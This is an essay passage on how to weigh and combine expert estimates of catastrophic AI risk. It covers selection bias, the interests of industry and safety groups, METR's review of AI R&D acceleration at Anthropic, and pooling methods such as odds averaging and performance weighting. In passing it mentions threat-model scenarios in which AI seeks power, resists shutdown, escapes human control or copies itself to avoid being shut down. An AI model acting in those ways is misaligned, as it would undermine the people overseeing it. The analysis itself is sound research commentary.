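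A made-up example shows how large a gap this sorting can produce. Suppose 1,000 computer science graduates read the same evidence. Because they differ in temperament or earlier beliefs, 800 conclude that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 200 put the chance at 20%. They then choose jobs without learning anything more or changing their minds.

| Job | Gave 2% | Gave 20% | Average estimate |
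|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 8 | 60 | 17.9% |
| Building AI systems | 240 | 20 | 3.4% |
| Something else | 552 | 120 | 5.2% |
| All graduates | 800 | 200 | 5.6% |

The safety researchers' average is more than five times the builders', although both groups have the same information. Selection can also shift forecasters' average. If 80 out of 100 forecasters say 1% and 20 say 20%, their average is 4.8%. If half of those who say 20% leave to work on AI safety, the average falls to 3.1%.

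Temperament may strongly influence researchers' views of AI risk. *Making AI Inevitable* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has said AI optimists and pessimists differ in disposition and mood, not on technical points, and that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed".

Surveys show the pattern that selection would produce. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, respondents rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and studying the subject may have persuaded them that the risks are not overstated.

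Organisers can add to the problem when they choose whom to invite. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been more worried than AI specialists in general.

Sometimes researchers can tell which way selection has pushed a result. METR (2026) reported that more and more programmers were refusing to join its study of how much AI speeds up programming, because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably the people AI helped most, so METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. It could work out the direction of the error because it noticed people staying away and knew why. Nobody keeps a similar record of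 forecasters who leave forecasting to work on AI safety, or of students who avoid AI because it frightens them.

### Interests on every side

Critics of the AI industry compare it with the tobacco industry but draw opposite conclusions. Yampolskiy notes that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and thinks AI developers have the same motive to deny danger, since regulation threatens their livelihood. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a December 1953 meeting where cigarette executives decided to keep calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something radically different by flooding public debate with possible future risks.

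Developers could gain by playing down AI risk, which may keep regulators away, or by playing it up, which may advertise how powerful their products are or lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In 2023, Marc Andreessen called some of the people warning about AI "self-interested opportunists" who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. As an AI investor, he had an interest in lighter regulation himself.

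Executives have issued warnings themselves. Goudarzi (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the more than 350 people who signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. Their signatures don't show why they signed, and critics mostly infer the motive from who might benefit. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports a simpler explanation from the head of a consultancy, that the executives mean what they say. It adds that the warnings could backfire by encouraging voters to demand regulation.

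People who sign a public statement don't always believe everything it says either. In March 2023 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, partly because of the risk to humanity's survival. *Why They're Worried* (2023), which draws on interviews with some of the expert signatories, reports that many were far more concerned about existing problems. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi valued the letter as an acknowledgement that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

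There is little sign that ordinary employees in the industry play down the risks. In Grace's 2023 survey, people in industry and universities gave the same median estimate. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but they were the least inclined of the three groups to agree that safety work wastes time.

AI safety organisations have interests too. One member of the forum claimed that safety researchers had a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate. Another found this baffling, since anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because people who have already chosen the career depend on others taking the risk seriously. A third member objected that such explanations are too easy to produce, since one could also say that developers understate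 the danger for profit, or that nuclear experts exaggerate the danger of nuclear war. Tetlock's nuclear specialists did have a motive to exaggerate, yet they gave lower estimates than the generalists.

Futurologists sell books and lectures, and dramatic forecasts probably sell better than dull ones. Academics depend less on any particular forecast, but their colleagues may think less of them if they make claims they can't prove.

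Knowing these interests helps people decide how much a statement should change their minds. Suppose a charity that raises money to prevent AI disasters would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.6 if it were low. Its warning multiplies the odds of high risk by 1.5, so someone who gave high risk a 10% chance should raise that to about 14%. A developer who would lose money by issuing a warning might do so with probability 0.3 if the risk were high and 0.05 if it were low. That warning multiplies the odds by 6, so it should move the same person from 10% to 40%.

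If the developer said nothing, the 10% estimate should fall only to about 8%, because the developer would probably have stayed silent in either case. If the charity said nothing, it should fall to about 3%. A safety researcher who says the risk is low therefore deserves as much attention as a developer who says it is high. However, it is hard to know whether a developer's warning really goes against the developer's interest. A resignation is easier to interpret than an interview because the person gives up a job, though resigning can also make someone famous.

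### Why the field was quiet

Some AI researchers have described what kept them or their colleagues from worrying. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 essay in New Scientist, David Krueger recalls hearing arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown. He assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction, but after ten years in the field he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical".

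By 2012, in Krueger's account, AI had been through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks, such as driving. When people outside the field began to raise the alarm, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction, though Krueger found that the researchers often didn't know the arguments. The field's culture also favoured experiments, and no safe experiment can show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

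Krueger is one worried researcher describing colleagues who disagree with him, and they might tell the story differently. Field's survey supports him on one point, since most respondents were barely familiar with instrumental convergence. If Krueger is right, AI researchers' silence before 2023 was poor evidence that AI was safe. He had taken that silence as a sign that someone had examined the arguments for AI risk and found them weak, and others may have done the same.

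Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has worked in AI since 1986, gives a more personal explanation in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI risk before it came out and understood the argument, but he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He explains that most people want to think of themselves as good, and that suspecting their life's work might be destructive is painful, which makes reassuring arguments very welcome.

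When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and during 2023 he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He already knew the argument about danger, so he changed his mind mainly because of evidence of what AI could do. He also began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

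This is testimony against interest, because Bengio was casting doubt on his own life's work. It is also a single, selected case, since a researcher who studied the same arguments and stayed calm would have less reason to write an essay about it. Bengio warns that he probably still has biases, and says that neither certainty about doom nor ridicule of other people's fears fits the evidence.

He also describes how scientists with the same information can choose to say different things. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi, who gave it about a 10% chance, thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. An outsider who heard only their public statements might have thought they disagreed about the physics.

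### What developers' warnings assume

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University studied the assumptions behind such warnings by comparing more than a century of writing about technological change. They divided the writers into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics. They left aside whether the result would be good or bad, and did not survey developers or check the accuracy of developers' predictions.

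Fisher and Severini found that the two camps disagreed on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, keep its pace or stall. They argue that technical knowledge can't settle these questions, so people answer them from their beliefs about history. In the early twentieth century, for example, the historian Henry Adams derived a law of progress from the growth of coal production and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and predicted a ceiling of about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

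From this, Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as AI developers. The study supports that advice, but it gives no evidence that developers are insincere. It helps explain why someone might fear AI and build it anyway. People who think powerful AI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, and the more people believe this, the more likely it becomes. Krueger adds that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them extremely rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone. If fifty people each took that gamble independently, the chance of everyone being killed would be about 40%.

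The study is less convincing on whether innovation will accelerate. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Whether AI is reversing that trend is partly a matter of measurement, and AI companies have the best data.

### What only insiders can see

In August 2026 Anthropic began showing some of these data to METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. METR saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try the models itself.

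The doubled pace that METR reported in November applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis of test scores put the new pace at 1.9 times the earlier pace, but that other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team members did not all agree, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It roughly guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

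METR chose among these figures partly on evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and even safety-minded, but a company with something to hide could give it too. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

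The assessment strongly supports consulting insiders, but mainly for their records, which were much more useful than their impressions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast. Both could be true, since an engineer may set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for a training run. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

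Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

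This supports Yampolskiy's accusation better than a comparison with tobacco does, though the understatement was fairly small and Anthropic itself gave METR the private version. In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned publicly that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun human control. Both people who say developers exaggerate and people who say they minimise could therefore cite Anthropic, which warned about the future while understating how fast it was already moving.

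Outsiders who can't check Anthropic's evidence can at least consider METR's interests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It nevertheless risked losing future access by criticising Anthropic's public report shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. An organisation that studies AI's dangers might also gain from finding serious ones. Yet METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both findings are reasons to believe that METR is honest, but they can't show that its estimate is right.

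Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. His agreement gives outsiders little additional reason to believe those conclusions, because he was relying on the same hidden evidence. Anthropic had asked for similar trust before. It credited an earlier jump in its models' abilities to human researchers, and conceded that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

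Superforecasters can't update on information that a company keeps private. Anthropic's employees may use a model for some time before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. In September 2026, a superforecaster who wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would have found the figure in the public report, a factor of less than 2.

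## How should conflicting expert judgements be combined?

A superforecaster and an Anthropic engineer might disagree about AI because they have different information. But disagreement can persist after both sides have read the same arguments. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent four months explaining their reasons to each other. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Someone who needs a single number could use either estimate or a number in between, unless neither is worth using.

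### When equals disagree

Philosophers usually begin with easier cases, such as two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, although both are normally good at this. In a talk reported in the Swarthmore Phoenix (*Philosopher Urges Epistemological Conciliation*, 2007), the philosopher David Christensen argued that neither friend can dismiss the other's answer simply because it is different. Each should look for an explanation of the disagreement that is "independent of my reasoning on the matter under dispute". If one of them has drunk most of the wine, that is a reason to trust the other. If they find no such reason, each should move towards the other's answer. Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) starts from the observation that everyone reasons imperfectly from incomplete evidence, and that rational people take this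 into account.

Adam Elga, another philosopher, holds that people who consider each other equally reliable should give both opinions equal weight. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the official results. Whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% sure of being right. After enough races, this friend will be confident of being the better judge. Elga thinks it is absurd to become confident of this without checking any results, and concludes that the 70% was unjustified from the start.

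Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two people study the same facts, and one concludes that a claim is 80% likely while the other says 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But if the facts support 20%, the person who read them correctly has to move as far as the person who misread them. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. They settle on 80% and consider themselves reasonable. The same could happen with AI risk. If both groups' estimates are too high or both are too low, any number between them will be wrong too.

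Kelly does not think people should ignore those who disagree with them. He imagines a mathematician who has a valid proof, shows it to several colleagues separately and hears from each that it contains a mistake. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is sound, because people sometimes feel certain of bad proofs. The proof is still a reason to believe its conclusion, but as more colleagues independently reject it, their opinions carry more weight relative to the proof, until they determine what the mathematician should believe.

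Philosophers have not settled how to combine conflicting expert judgements. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Cohen replies to Kelly that something close to equal weight has to be correct. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is less confident in his own view than he would be if all the excellent people in his field accepted it, but he suspects he is still a bit more confident than his view allows.

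The dispute matters most to people who have studied the arguments about AI and reached their own conclusion. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only the opinions of a group of equally reliable people should give those opinions equal weight. A layperson who cannot judge the technical arguments is in nearly that position, if the experts are equally reliable.

### Are these groups equals?

Kelly defines two people as equals on a question if they have the same evidence and are about equally reliable on the subject. AI developers and superforecasters have different evidence, because developers can see unreleased models. Which group is more reliable depends on the question. In the tournament, the experts forecast the results of AI tests better than the superforecasters did but were worse on climate technology, and neither group has a track record of forecasting extinction.

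Elga accepts that someone may be an equal on arithmetic but not on ethics. He also thinks people seldom regard their opponents as equals in large disputes, because such disputes involve many related disagreements. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann therefore already thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions that bear on abortion, and has no reason to expect her to be right about abortion itself.

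Disagreements about AI come in clusters too. A worried researcher may think that superforecasters are wrong about how fast AI will improve, how much power intelligence brings and how well governments will cope, and may therefore dismiss their 0.38% estimate. A superforecaster can dismiss the 3% estimate in the same way. Elga's reasoning allows both dismissals, so it is little help to anyone choosing between the two estimates. An outsider with no view on the related questions has less reason to dismiss either one. The experts have been more accurate on the related questions answered so far, which are mainly about AI's abilities, so it makes sense to trust them more on those and keep an open mind about the rest.

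### Two ways to take an average

The simplest way to combine probabilities is a weighted average:

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that person or group *i* gives, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, 3% and 0.38% average to 1.69%.

The main alternative is to average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so 3% corresponds to odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.0309, and 0.38% to about 0.0038. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it is about 0.0109, which corresponds to a probability of 1.07%. With weights, the formula is

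$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

| Weights | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| AI experts count double | 2.13% | 1.52% |
| Superforecasters count double | 1.25% | 0.76% |

The plain average is right if one of the two groups has the true figure and nobody knows which. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%, the overall risk is 1.69%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity, and an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

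The two rules also respond differently to extreme opinions. Suppose the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%. The average would fall only slightly, to 1.5%, because the experts' 3% still counts for half of it. The geometric mean would fall to about 0.02%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thinks, so anyone who uses it has to decide how to handle such answers.

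One argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose both groups see a warning sign that multiplies the odds of extinction by 20. The geometric mean rises to 17.8% in either case, while the plain average rises to 25.6% if they pool first and 22.7% if they update first.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warned that averages can mislead when people multiply several uncertain probabilities. Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%, and argued that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. In a forum discussion of the essay, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple averages.

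If nine estimates of a risk are 0.1% and a tenth is 30%, their average is about 3.1%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.2%. If each estimate is the risk in one of ten equally likely scenarios, an insurer should charge for a 3.1% risk. If they are ten people's guesses about the same risk, and the person who said 30% is probably confused, 0.2% may be closer to the truth. With AI, it is hard to know whether the most worried people are confused or have noticed something the others missed.

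Both rules always give a result between the original estimates, which is a mistake if people have separate evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 1%, and then two researchers make unrelated discoveries and each arrives at 10%. Each discovery multiplied the odds by 11, so someone who knew about both should multiply the original odds by 121 and arrive at 55%. The tournament's participants had mostly shared their reasons, so their estimates should not be combined in this way. This method might suit the estimates of an engineer with access to secret test results and a biologist with access to secret laboratory results.

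The 3% figure is the median of the AI experts' estimates, so a committee that uses it has already accepted one rule for pooling them. But a quarter of those experts said 12% or more.

### Weights from test questions

Giving every expert equal weight is hard to defend if some are better at the task than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to set the weights by testing the experts. Analysts have used it for problems with little data, such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

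The organiser first asks each expert questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. Over twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. An expert with eight true values outside the range from low to high is badly overconfident.

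Cooke turns this into a calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true value by giving a wide enough range. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off still take part, but their answers get zero weight. This avoids arguments about titles or professions, because a professor and a student with the same scores have the same influence.

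The tournament asked for probabilities, not ranges, so its forecasts would need a cruder version of performance weighting. One option is to weight each group by the probability it gave to what later happened. For the four AI results known by 2025, the experts' combined probability was about 65 times the superforecasters'. The experts would therefore get over 98% of the weight, and the weighted average probability of extinction would be 2.96%. But the four results were not independent, and counting them as one reduces the ratio to about 2.8 and the estimate to 2.32%.

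The weights also depend on the choice of test questions. Questions about climate technology would have given the superforecasters more weight. Cooke's method works best when the test questions closely resemble the real one, but human extinction caused by technology has no past cases to ask about. The experts' better predictions of AI's test scores would therefore be a poor reason to give them 98% of the weight on extinction.

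### How a hundred experts can count as five

Averaging forecasts makes them more accurate because people's errors partly cancel out, but this works only if their errors differ. If everyone has been misled by the same paper, asking more people will not remove the error they share.

Suppose *n* experts make errors of a typical size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 they all make the same error. When each expert's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance

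$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

For independent experts, it would be σ² divided by their number. So the group is as good as this many independent experts:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent experts is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 5. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 5 here. At the same correlation, all 2,778 respondents to Grace's 2023 survey would count as about five. A large survey measures researchers' beliefs precisely, but it cannot remove an error they share.

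Nobody has measured *r*, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for forecasts of AI catastrophe, since the errors aren't known. It is unlikely to be zero, because AI researchers read many of the same papers, people with similar temperaments may enter the same profession, and superforecasters discuss questions with one another.

People in the same profession tend to make similar errors, which is a good reason to consult several professions even if one is slightly better than the others. Suppose that errors correlate at 0.2 within a profession and not at all between professions. Fifty AI researchers and fifty superforecasters would then count as about nine independent experts, while a hundred people from either group would count as about five. In reality the two groups' errors probably correlate too, since both underestimated AI's progress, so the gain would be smaller.

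People's errors also correlate when they copy the same prominent person. In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel worried that this was happening with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, with Nick Bostrom, had done the most to develop and spread concern about AI risk. Yudkowsky had begun to write that misaligned AI (AI that pursues the wrong goals) was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

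Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's past predictions. At about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human abilities, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers in a basement who find a key insight and need little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and the systems that later succeeded needed enormous amounts of both. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better.

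A critic replied that Yudkowsky had produced important ideas when few others were thinking about the problem, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry", since people who never make bold claims have no embarrassing ones in their past. The critic thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky deserved more of this deference than almost anyone. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker may still give unreliable probabilities. The first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may be too attached to it. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and original ideas, so Garfinkel's conclusion went beyond his evidence.

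How to combine expert judgements depends on the question being asked. A committee deciding which dangers to investigate should want original thinkers, including some who are often wrong, but one that needs a probability should care more about calibration. It could also correct for overconfidence before averaging the estimates. For example, if only half of an expert's past claims at 90% confidence came true, the committee could treat that expert's next 90% estimate as 50%.

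One very confident person can have a large effect on a small panel's combined estimate. If ten members say 3% and an eleventh says 99%, the average is 11.7% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 6%. If several of the ten have raised their estimates out of respect for the eleventh, that person's opinion counts more than once.

### One link at a time

So far, each group has supplied a single number for the whole question. But extinction from AI depends on a chain of events, and different people may know most about different links. This invented example has three:

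| Link | AI researchers | Generalist forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a system capable enough to threaten humanity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The system escapes human control, if it exists | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| It kills everyone, if it escapes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All three | 3.2% | 0.25% |

Suppose a committee uses the researchers' estimates for the first two links, which are mostly about how AI systems work, and the generalists' estimate for the last, which depends on how people and governments respond. Its estimate would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8%. The plain average of the two groups' totals is about 1.7%, so using each group where it seems strongest roughly halves the estimate.

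The calculation also helps locate the source of the disagreement. The researchers' total is about 13 times the generalists'. The first link accounts for a factor of 1.6, the second for a factor of 2 and the last for a factor of 4. More evidence about AI's abilities could therefore close only a small part of the gap. The committee would learn more by asking biologists and security specialists how a hostile system might kill people in remote places.

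When different people estimate different links, they all have to picture the same thing, because every link after the first assumes that the earlier ones have happened. A generalist who gives 0.1 for the last link may be imagining a clever program that hides on the internet, while the researchers are imagining something that can design weapons and run factories. The committee would then be multiplying the researchers' probability for one system by the generalist's estimate for a weaker one. The committee should describe the system in detail before asking about the last link, and ask again if people's reasons show that they had something else in mind.

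The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Averaging the two groups' answers at each link and then multiplying gives 0.65 × 0.075 × 0.25, or 1.2%, rather than the 1.7% from multiplying first. Averaging first ignores the tendency of people who are pessimistic about one link to be pessimistic about the others. A chain can also leave out other ways for the disaster to happen. The table doesn't cover a person using an obedient AI to cause extinction, for example.

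### Eight weeks of argument

Pooling may be unnecessary if people can find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to the tournament, with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The institute chose them partly because they had explained their forecasts well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them, so they represent people who could argue the worried side well rather than AI researchers as a whole.

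The study addressed the main complaint about the tournament, that participants had barely discussed AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read recommended essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could do this well.

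Both groups still hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics said.

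| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

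The two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming, and nearly agreed that it might eventually go very badly. They disagreed mostly about speed. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a cleverer species, had wiped out many others. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

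Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might bring the two sides closer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

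Even a very informative question has a small expected effect if the surprising answer is unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. The sceptic would raise the risk to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if not. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 1%, because someone who expects to be more worried later should already be more worried now. The event would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but leave it far below 20%.

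Scientists in other fields also tend to keep their views when they work with their critics. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the participants surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that perfectly rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they started with the same prior beliefs, know each other's current estimates, and know that everyone is rational. The sceptics and the worried participants knew each other's estimates and kept disagreeing, which suggests that they started from different beliefs or were less than perfectly rational. Probably both are true. Their different ideas about how quickly the world changes look like different starting beliefs,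 and no short-term question about AI is likely to settle which is right.

When expert opinions are far apart, the combined estimate depends heavily on the pooling rule. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, about a sixth as much.

### Are the numbers too poor to use?

Perhaps such numbers shouldn't be combined at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore them because nobody has a good basis for these particular estimates. The two Princeton computer scientists don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, although a podcast episode, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of such reasoning.

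An estimate of the chance of extinction from AI could be based on similar past cases, a theory of how it would happen, or personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from similar drivers' accidents, but there are no similar cases for extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, though none has happened in human history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and governments. That leaves personal judgement, and the forecasters in one forecasting tournament mostly reasoned by telling plausible stories, as anyone might. Estimates from the upper quarter of AI experts and the lower quarter of superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

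Personal judgement can still deserve trust if the person has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two answered different sets of ordinary questions, showing reliably that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

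These enormous numbers come partly from mixing a few rare events with many common ones. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. If someone gave each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and those forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the disasters happened. Such a test could therefore detect people who exaggerate small risks in general. But nobody has 300 resolved questions about disasters from new technology, and skill at judging other small risks might not carry over to AI, so the objection still holds for AI.

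Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that pooling helps, because forecasters may share biases. They think people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about AI are more likely to become forecasters. They say less about biases in the other direction because, in their view, those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether a law is legitimate, but it does not help establish how large the risk is, since errors can also make estimates too low.

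Earlier research found that domain experts did worse than superforecasters, which is an argument for choosing the superforecasters if only one group can be relied on. The forecasting tournament's later results weaken that argument, especially for questions about AI.

Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2024 study and then for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (August 2024) that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. A summary of the article adds that they let people check whose predictions about AI progress come true, and that they work alongside other tools such as scenario planning. Such checks are mainly possible for milestones, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of those. But a number also gives people a definite estimate to argue with, whereas an official who calls the risk "small" might mean 10% or one in a million.

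A single number can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests giving two. If you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides do not, but have not seen the other three, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility, and thinks such methods suit AI risk because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. A minister who hears "somewhere between 0.4% and 3%" learns more about the state of knowledge than one who hears "1.69%". But that range covers only the gap between two medians, and many individual forecasters fall outside it.

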